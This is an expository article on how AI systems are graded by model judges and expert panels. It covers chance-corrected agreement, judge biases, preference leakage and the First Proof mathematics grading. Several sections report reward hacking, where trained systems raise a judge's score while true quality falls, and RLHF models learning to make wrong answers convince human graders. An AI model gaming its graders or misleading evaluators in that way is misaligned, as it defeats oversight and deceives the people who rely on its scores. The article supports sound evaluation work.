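Most reports on a judge give its raw agreement with human graders, which includes agreement that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is defined as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which the two graders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

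Suppose an expert and a judge each choose the better answer in 100 pairs.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prefers A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Expert prefers B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs, so p_o is 0.80. Each chooses A 60% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both would choose B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so p_e is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

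*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports both figures for 21 judges from nine providers, based on about 541,000 verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, one of them objectively correct, GPT-5.4 came close to the example above, with raw agreement of 81.2% and a kappa of 0.61. The two figures were much further apart on MT-Bench, where experts stated which chatbot answers they preferred. Raw agreement there was 79% to 85% and kappa was 0.38 to 0.51, with gaps of 33.8 to 41.3 points.

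Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for this gap, can't account for all of it. With two equally common labels, a judge with accuracy a has a kappa of 2a − 1, so the gap is 1 − a, the judge's error rate. A judge with 85% accuracy would have a gap of 15 points. The rest probably comes from comparisons that the experts called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out but the kappa seems to include.

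A hypothetical judge shows how this could happen. Experts prefer the first answer in 100 comparisons, prefer the second in another 100 and call 100 a tie. The judge gets 170 of the 200 decided comparisons right but recognizes only 30 of the ties. Its published raw agreement leaves out the ties, so it is 170/200, or 85%. Over all 300 comparisons the judge agrees with the experts on 200, or 67%. Chance agreement with three equally common labels would be 33%, which makes kappa 0.50. On the decided comparisons alone, kappa would be 0.70. Of the 35-point gap between the published 85% and the kappa of 0.50, 15 points therefore come from correcting for chance and 20 from the judge's trouble with ties. A judge with "85% agreement" can be mediocre, but an evaluator who wants to fix it needs to know which problem it has.

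Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If experts label 950 of 1,000 outputs harmless and a safety judge passes all 1,000, the judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

The judges' rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. The judges' scores on MT-Bench were so close that small differences decided their ranks. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness.

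### Order, length and layout

When a judge compares two answers, their order shouldn't affect the verdict. Yang and colleagues swapped the order on LLMBar and found that the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32% of pairs. MiniMax-M2.7, a much better judge, still changed its verdict on 14.7%.

The effect of position bias on a score depends on how the evaluator orders the answers. Suppose a new system is better than the old one on 70% of pairs, and the judge is right except on a random 15% of pairs, where it always picks the answer shown first. If the new system always comes first, it wins 0.85 × 70 + 15 = 74.5% of comparisons. If it always comes second, it wins 59.5%. Random order gives 67%, which favors neither system but understates the difference between them.

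Another remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that this cancels the effect of position but also discards any other preference the judge had on the pairs counted as ties. An evaluator should therefore report how many verdicts reversed.

Running a judge repeatedly with the answers in the same order won't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with itself on repeated runs. They also presented every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%.

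| Judge | Agreement with itself, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.4 points | 0.72 |

Of the 21 judges, the most repeatable one had the worst position bias. The models were tested with step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so a judge that reasons at length may behave differently.

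The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length between two answers (below 0.011 for every judge), and they suggest that the problem has shrunk since 2023. Yang and colleagues added neutral filler to answers and found a length bias of 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for the MiniMax models. A correlation across ordinary answers can be near zero even if padding would change some verdicts, because those answers also differ in many other ways. An evaluator whose system has recently become wordier should rely more on the padding test.

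Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organization RAND, to check four judges on four benchmarks, and found none that was reliable on all of them. When the judges graded student essays and responses to harmful requests, they were on average least stable when only the spacing or indentation changed. Each of these tests used ten items, which is enough to reveal a problem but too few to rank the judges.

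Judges are also less consistent when the answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set. A single model wrote all six in the hard set, where inconsistency was about three times as high. Even the best judges gave contradictory judgments on nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Teams that compare successive versions of one product usually face comparisons like those in the hard set. Having the judge write its own grading criteria first reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16%.

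### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can protect against a change or a bias in one of them, but it helps less when its members often make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges.

Asking the same judge several times adds very little information. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by a Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95), or 1.04, independent votes.

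Using judges from different companies helps, but less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, while its best member alone scored 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

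People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. An evaluator also needs human labels to identify the best member of a panel, so using the whole panel can still be safer when labels are scarce. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still outperformed any single one.

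The larger danger is treating the votes as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether one set of responses was better than the other. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they counted each of the ten judges' votes as an independent observation, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

They also found that frontier models, the most capable ones, made quite different mistakes from small open models, with an error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to a panel of six frontier judges doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. But majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small judges make more mistakes. A panel of three frontier judges reached 93.3%.

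### When systems become better than the judge

Freezing the judge's version and prompt prevents the problems described so far, but it doesn't keep the judge accurate. According to *PromptOps*, the prompt needs continuing maintenance because the cases the judge grades keep changing. For example, the systems under test eventually become better than the judge at the task.

Kim and colleagues, who found that judges underrate models stronger than themselves, also measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time.

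Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. A system earns a point whenever its answer matches the judge's, whether that answer is right or wrong. The table uses the 60% figure and plausible overlaps between the judge's mistakes and each system's.

| System's correct answers | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
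| 600 | 540 | 140 | 84 | 62.4% |
| 900 | 770 | 70 | 42 | 81.2% |
| 960 | 785 | 25 | 15 | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |

The judge slightly overrates the weakest system. Its scores stop tracking ability for systems more accurate than the judge itself, and the system that is right 96% of the time scores lower than the one that is right 90% of the time. A perfect system can score only 80%, the judge's own accuracy. Kohli cites a related limit on correcting such scores: if the judge is no more capable than the system, no statistical correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

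This model of judging is harsh, since a real judge reads the answer and may recognize a good one it couldn't have produced. Still, Norman and colleagues' results suggest that ability matters a lot where answers are objectively right or wrong. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, the same three models scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. A team that chose GPT-4o in 2024 and kept it would have lost little on preference questions, but would now have a weak judge of difficult mathematics and code.

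### When systems resemble the judge

Systems can also become more like the judge if they are trained on similar data with similar methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favor models that make the same mistakes they do. In the study, 39 models answered each of 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Their similarity measure is like Cohen's kappa and removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

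Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the lower-scoring model higher. Goel and colleagues note that they could not establish that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

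They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across companies. Kim and colleagues found the same on their own data. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models to test whether this happens because strong models fail only the hardest questions, which everyone fails. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between the frontier judges' errors on one dataset (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and reduced it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Their measure of difficulty came from weaker models, though, so it may miss what makes a question hard for a strong one.

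Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with cheaper, specialized decision models and found that the two kinds tended to make the same mistakes.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also measured how much judges favor their own model family. Eight judges ranked answers to medical questions without knowing which model had written each one. They placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. The judges in the main test were given five explicit criteria. Judges' preference for their own answers was about the same without the criteria (1.26 positions) as with them (1.22), so the criteria neither caused nor prevented it.

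Comparing different judges on the same answers helps separate favoritism from quality, since a family's answers might be better. *Who Judges Matters* also makes this comparison. The same-family effect shrank by 61% when its analysis accounted for the probability each judge's model assigned to the text, so much of the preference may be for familiar-looking writing.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a new model on text that another model wrote. If the model that wrote the text is also the judge, or is related to it, the new model may pick up a style that the judge favors. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and tested it with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge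 the resulting students against one another.

The leakage score compares two judges. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini prefers that same student in 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two judges. For the two kinds of student, it was 24% and 28% for GPT-4o with Gemini, 16% and 22% for Llama with Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o with Llama.

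Every large score involved Gemini, so the effect isn't universal. But GPT-4o and Llama could still have been biased despite their near-zero scores. If they prefer similar answers, each will also favor the other's student, and a score based on the difference between them won't detect that bias.

Leakage was weaker when the teacher and judge were more distantly related. These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini, with students built on the small model Mistral-7B.

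| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold. Training a student on the teacher's choices between answers, instead of on the teacher's text, reduced the score to 5.2%. Leakage was lowest for mathematical questions and higher for subjective tasks such as writing.

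Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could barely recognize their students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available by the time of the rewriting test, so Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 as the judge, an example of the first problem in this section.

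The 2026 work on family preference makes this mechanism plausible for newer models, but it doesn't trace training data, so it isn't a direct test. The effect on real leaderboards is also uncertain. Li and colleagues compared a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 with one based on human votes. Three models trained on text from the GPT family ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on the GPT-4 leaderboard, which is a small difference in a very small sample.

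An evaluator who knows where a system's training data came from can choose an unrelated judge, but most developers don't disclose the source. A control judge can partly make up for this. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for a dental hygiene coach, flags a judge for favoring a related system only if it prefers that system more strongly than a judge from neither system's family does, by more than chance would explain. Human labels allow a more direct correction. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related model more often than an unrelated one, by 17.8 points. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

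### When systems are trained towards the judge's scores

The third mechanism is the most direct. If developers use a judge's scores to train a system, they also reward the bad answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If a developer keeps only answers that score 4 points above average, those answers are on average 2 points better, and the other 2 points are error. Selecting for higher scores adds more points of error. This happens even if a team never trains on the judge and only tries many versions of a product and keeps the one with the highest score.

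With enough training, true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied this in reward models, which score outputs during training and usually learn from human preferences. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that the gap between the reward model's score and true quality grew as optimization got stronger, predictably enough to fit a formula.

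*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models trained against written grading criteria. In a medical experiment, the grader's score and a separate, trusted score rose together at first. The trusted score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the grader's score kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak. Both results come from questions unlike those the models had trained on, where the damage was greatest.

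Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The survey also reports that judges that reason before grading were more accurate than simpler judges on validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained other models against them. So a judge's kappa on a fixed benchmark doesn't predict how well it will hold up as a training target.

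The final evaluation therefore needs a grader that was not used in training or selection. Another judge model is only a partial solution, because it may share the first one's errors. Human labels are a better check, even if they cover only a small share of the outputs.

### Where judges work well

People use model judges despite these problems because the alternatives are expensive and imperfect. At the prices Li paid in 2026, grading an item of roughly 600 tokens (a token is usually a word or part of one) cost about $0.0016 with a strong judge and $0.0002 with a cheap one. Ten thousand gradings by the strong judge would therefore cost about $16. Feng and colleagues found that graduate-level researchers needed 7.3 minutes for an easy comparison and 10.4 for a hard one, so 10,000 easy comparisons would take a person about 1,200 hours. Grading longer outputs and running each comparison in both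 orders would multiply the judge's cost several times, but it would still be cheaper than paying people.

The saving is smaller if the evaluator counts the human labels needed to check the judge. But a few hundred labels can be enough to check a judge that grades many thousands of outputs, as long as neither the judge nor the outputs change much.

Model judges can also be more consistent than people. In tests by Feng and colleagues, human graders contradicted themselves on about 33% of complex comparisons when the order changed, while the best model judges did so on nearly a quarter. This consistency makes a judge useful for detecting a change between two versions of one product, where a stable bias may largely cancel out. A judge is less useful for comparing products from different families, because its bias may favor one of them.

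On some tasks, model judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. For *PRBench* (2025), models and experts decided whether answers to 101 professional tasks met specific criteria. The best judge's kappa with the experts averaged 0.605, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. On technical support questions, Yang and colleagues found that the best judge reached 0.62 and humans 0.56. On PandaLM, however, the best judge reached 0.75 and humans 0.92.

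A judge that matches the experts' kappa could replace one of them without lowering agreement. This doesn't show that the judge or the experts are right, and a kappa of about 0.6 leaves a lot of disagreement. Judges do better on simpler decisions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that the best judges scored about 96% on basic quality and security checks, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

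The strongest argument for using a model to judge systems better than itself is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors takes longer. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks of this kind. The argument is strong when the judge can run a program's tests or compare an answer with a trusted solution, but weaker for open-ended advice. A judge needs information about a dangerous drug interaction to notice that a medical answer omits it, and a judge trained on the same sources as the system may lack that information too.

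## Checking a panel of experts

Evaluators who doubt a judge model or an answer key usually turn to qualified people. *QEDBench* (2026), for example, compared judge models with human graders on university-level mathematical proofs. Llama 4 Maverick inflated scores by up to 0.36 on average, on a test where the human graders gave the best system an average of 0.91. The 0.36 measures the judge's bias only if the human graders were accurate and consistent. Their credentials are weak evidence of this, because a professor who grades 200 proofs in a month may become stricter over that time, or more willing to accept an AI assistant's suggestions.

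### Standards that change during grading

Examination boards use the term "rater drift" for a gradual change in how strictly someone marks. Suppose a marker grades 600 essays in random order and gives the first 200 an average of 12 out of 20 and the last 200 an average of 11. Because the order was random, the two groups are unlikely to differ that much in quality, so the marker has probably become stricter.

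People who grade AI outputs may also change what they are looking for. They need criteria to grade the outputs, but they learn what the criteria should be by grading. Shankar (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, calls this criteria drift and notes that some criteria depend on the particular outputs a grader has seen. A grader who has never seen an invented citation may not check citations, but may check every one after finding three. The later grades are better, but they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. If the panel fixed its criteria on the first day, the grades would stay comparable, but the panel would have to apply criteria it knows to be incomplete. A reasonable compromise is to settle the criteria while grading a trial batch and then regrade that batch.

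Turnover can change a panel's verdicts even if no member changes how they judge. Suppose three members each pass 50% of outputs and three each pass 70%, for an average of 60%. If two of the stricter members leave and two equally qualified people who pass 70% replace them, the average rises to 67%.

Graders may also work less carefully at some times than at others. *Is there a "weekend effect" in adenoma detection rate?*, a study at one hospital, found that doctors detected fewer precancerous growths in the bowel at weekends, mainly because they spent less time looking. The effect was mostly among junior doctors. The study did not measure fatigue, so a rushed schedule could explain the result just as well as tiredness. In either case, evaluators can use the time graders spend on each item as a simple warning sign.

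### Outputs too long to check

Some AI outputs are too long for any panel to check. In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it was released as computer-checkable code, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. Reading the code at one line a second without a break would take about 197 days.

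Shorter outputs cause a less obvious problem, because a grader who runs out of time can still return a verdict. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, one of them wrong, and a referee has time to check ten steps chosen at random. The referee finds the error 25% of the time. If two referees choose their steps independently, at least one finds it 44% of the time, and in the other 56% of cases both accept the wrong proof. If both check only the first ten steps, the second referee finds no errors that the first would miss.

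Training can make wrong answers harder to spot. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. The rate rose by 24.1% on questions about reading passages and by 18.3% on programming tasks.

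Such a change can look like progress. Suppose a model is right half the time, and the panel accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, or 60% overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the panel accepts 50% of them, overall acceptance rises to 70% while accuracy stays at 50%. The panel's specificity has fallen from 70% to 50%, although the same people are grading in the same way.

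The evaluators in this experiment had only minutes, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to specialists who have days. But the result is a good reason to keep a model's evaluators separate from the people whose approval trained it, and to give the evaluators enough time to check the work.

### AI assistance within the panel

Many panels now use AI. For *ProofLoom* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into computer-checkable form, an expert and GPT-5.6 Sol independently rated each translation from 1 to 7. If they agreed, that rating was final. Otherwise, a second expert saw both ratings and decided. This saves expert time, but the second expert never sees errors that the first expert and the model share. If the first expert misjudged 20 of the 105 translations and the model gave the same wrong rating to eight of them, the second expert could correct at most 12. Having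 the second expert also check a random sample of the agreed ratings would give some idea of how many shared errors remain.

Experts don't always defer to AI. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge marked three proofs as incomplete because they left out a case about cube numbers. Two experts accepted the proofs because they noticed that the propositions concerned only square numbers. But the experts' task was to decide whether the errors the AI reported were genuine, which catches its false alarms but not the errors it missed.

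Testing an AI grader can also be circular when the same experts help to run it and to test it. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) used an AI pipeline, both with and without a human expert, to grade AI-written proofs, and treated the human verdicts as the truth when measuring the pipeline's accuracy. If an expert reads a pipeline's analysis before deciding, the two will tend to agree more often, and the pipeline will look more accurate than it is.

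An evaluator can measure this influence, known as anchoring, by planting wrong suggestions. Suppose one group of experts grades 50 flawed outputs without help and accepts 5 of them. A comparable group grades the same outputs, each with an AI note marking it correct, and accepts 20. The notes raised the share of flawed outputs accepted from 10% to 40%.

### Loss of unaided skill

Regular use of AI may also affect how well experts work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures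 before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Chance is unlikely to explain the drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But the study can't show that AI caused the drop. It compared results before and after AI was introduced, without random assignment, so the season, the mix of patients or a longer trend could explain the drop. Once AI was available, doctors may also have examined a different kind of patient without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

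A later Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

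| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' rise while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not against a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things, and the Norwegian trial also lacked random assignment.

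Early training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors after their training and found that those who had learned with AI later performed better on quality measures, but six doctors are too few to settle the question. A loss of unaided skill is possible but far from established, and an evaluator who depends on unaided experts should test for it.

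A loss of this kind would distort an AI system's score if doctors' findings were the reference. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have adenomas. The doctors find 284 of these cases at first and 224 later. An AI system finds 320 both times, including all the cases the doctors find. Each case that the system correctly detects but the doctors miss counts as a false alarm, so its false alarms rise from 36 to 96 although the system hasn't changed.

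### How First Proof graded AI-written mathematics

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. The first ten problems appeared in February 2026 without a formal grading scheme (*First Proof*, 2026). Mathematicians discussed the AI solutions on an online message board, and Harvard FAS reports that the organizers found some of them nearly impossible to check. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had first thought its proof for Problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis.

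The second batch, in June, was much more formal. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees, three for each of ten problems. The systems produced 39 solutions. Editors replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger and sent each solution to two or three referees, so each referee had about three or four reports to write. They did most of the work at a two-day meeting, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The referees could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts, which the editors combined into one decision.

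The four grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as passing. When some referees asked where the boundaries lay, the editors said a revision was minor if the referee was so sure a competent mathematician could fix the error that nobody would need to review the correction. Seventeen solutions passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected.

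A correct and comprehensible solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations. Several passing solutions to Problem 2 closely followed a published paper without proper credit, which a journal would probably have treated as grounds for rejection. One referee was the author of that paper, so even this panel had some of the personal stake that LIBOR's panel banks had.

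Answers judged correct were also not always complete. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and even the mathematicians who contributed it had only a partial answer. One system, ProofCouncil, settled some cases but missed the connection behind the contributors' main result. All three referees still recommended only minor revisions, because the mathematics was correct and partly new.

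The grading needed specialists. AI solutions often explained routine steps in detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. A solution to Problem 5 cited a theorem as if it applied everywhere, when it applied only "almost everywhere," a technical term that allows exceptions. The error undermined the whole proof, and the editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding it.

### Where the referees disagreed

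One referee called ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions to the wording. The referees debated whether its solution to Problem 8 needed major revisions or should be rejected. They agreed that the proof relied on an unproved claim that was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. One referee was also undecided between major revisions and rejection for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 10. None of these disagreements was about whether a solution passed or failed.

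Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, provide indirect evidence that the referees agreed about failures. To build a test for automatic proof checkers, they dropped one error-prone system and kept only solutions that every referee had found seriously flawed or every referee had found essentially flawless, which left 13 flawed solutions and three correct ones. If the dropped system was Princeton's Momus, nine of whose ten solutions the editors rejected, then the other three systems had exactly 13 failing solutions between them, and the referees were unanimous about all 13. But the test leaves out every solution that passed with minor revisions, so a checker's score is weak evidence of how well it judges borderline cases.

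Howlett reported that ProofCouncil solved six or seven problems and ChatGPT four or five, explaining that some solutions fell near a "somewhat murky threshold." The editors' decisions give ProofCouncil six passes and ChatGPT five. ProofCouncil's possible seventh may instead be Problem 6. Technical errors prevented it from submitting anything for that problem, which the organizers thought it would plausibly have solved. *ProofCouncil* (2026) counts six correct solutions and excludes Problem 6 from further analysis. The same verdicts can therefore give ProofCouncil a score of 6 out of 10, 6 out of 9 or a hypothetical 7 out of 10.

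The third batch, in October, changed the grading again. Thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution needed an average of at least 0.5 to pass. A wrong solution could score lower than a blank one, which scored zero. Anthropic's system, Siege, left five problems blank and passed three.

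| System | Problems passed, June | Problems passed, October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model, used directly | 5 | 7 |

First Proof (2026) announced that both had solved two more problems than in June, which implies that ProofCouncil solved seven in June. The base models had improved, but the problems and scoring rules had also changed, which is why *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches. The totals don't show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the new problems and rules.

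Separate scores make the verdicts easier to interpret. Seven of the ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were correct, but only four had adequate citations. An average can still hide disagreement between referees, because two ratings of 0.5 produce the same passing score as a 1 and a 0.

### Checks on the panel

The basic check is blind double grading, in which two people judge each output without knowing which system produced it or what the other decided. This shows how often they disagree but can't reveal mistakes they share, so the panel also needs to grade some items with known answers.

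Examination boards often slip scripts with agreed marks into an examiner's pile. An evaluator can do the same with proofs by changing one step in a sound proof so that it fails. Suppose a panel catches 90 of 100 such errors in its first month and 78 of another 100 in its third. The drop is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so if the two sets were equally difficult, the panel has probably become less careful. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the catch rate is more useful for detecting a change than for estimating how many real errors the panel misses.

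Having the panel regrade old outputs alongside new ones shows how much of a change in scores comes from the panel and how much from the systems. Suppose a panel passes 60% of one system's outputs in January and 70% of its successor's in June. The evaluator mixes an unlabeled random sample of the January outputs into the June pile, and the panel now passes 68% of that sample. Apart from sampling error, eight of the ten points come from the panel's greater leniency and only two from the new system. Members who remember the old outputs may repeat their old verdicts, so the evaluator should give each member old outputs that member has not graded.

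Panel members should also disclose which AI tools they used and when. Ideally, they would record one verdict before consulting a tool and another afterward. Suppose an expert changes 30 of 200 verdicts after reading an AI's comments, and independent reviewers find that 22 changes were right and eight were wrong. The AI has raised the expert's accuracy by seven percentage points, but nobody could detect that gain or identify the eight new errors from the final verdicts alone.

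Later events can also test a panel's judgment. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 mathematics manuscripts it posted in October 2026 and revised 14 within days, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. If a panel had approved the three withdrawn papers beforehand, the withdrawals would be evidence against it. But a lack of corrections is only weak evidence that a paper is accurate, because people may not have read it closely.

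A formal proof is a stronger test. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks every step, so experts only need to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match the original problem. That is much less work than reading the whole proof, but it still requires judgment. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow with an added force, released in September 2026, came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one.

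### When to report a range

Two experts can differ because one has made a mistake or because they apply different reasonable standards. The practical way to tell is to have them record independent verdicts and then exchange reasons. An expert who has missed a counterexample will usually withdraw the verdict on seeing it. The disagreement over Problem 8 was about standards, since the referees already knew about the same gap and still differed over how serious it was.

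Some disputes come from an unstated assumption. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an example from Problem 7 of First Proof's first batch, where specialists normally assume that the groups have a property called linearity. Not all such groups have it, so a grader from another field could reject a valid proof for relying on it. The organizers can prevent this by stating the assumption in the problem.

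A panel that skips the discussion will report too much uncertainty. *RMA* (2026) had at least three experts judge each First Proof solution from the first batch and recorded the result as inconclusive unless they were unanimous. This rule is cautious, but if three experts each independently misjudge 10% of clear-cut solutions, they will disagree on about 27% of them. The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam also showed that a disagreement rate should not be read as an error rate.

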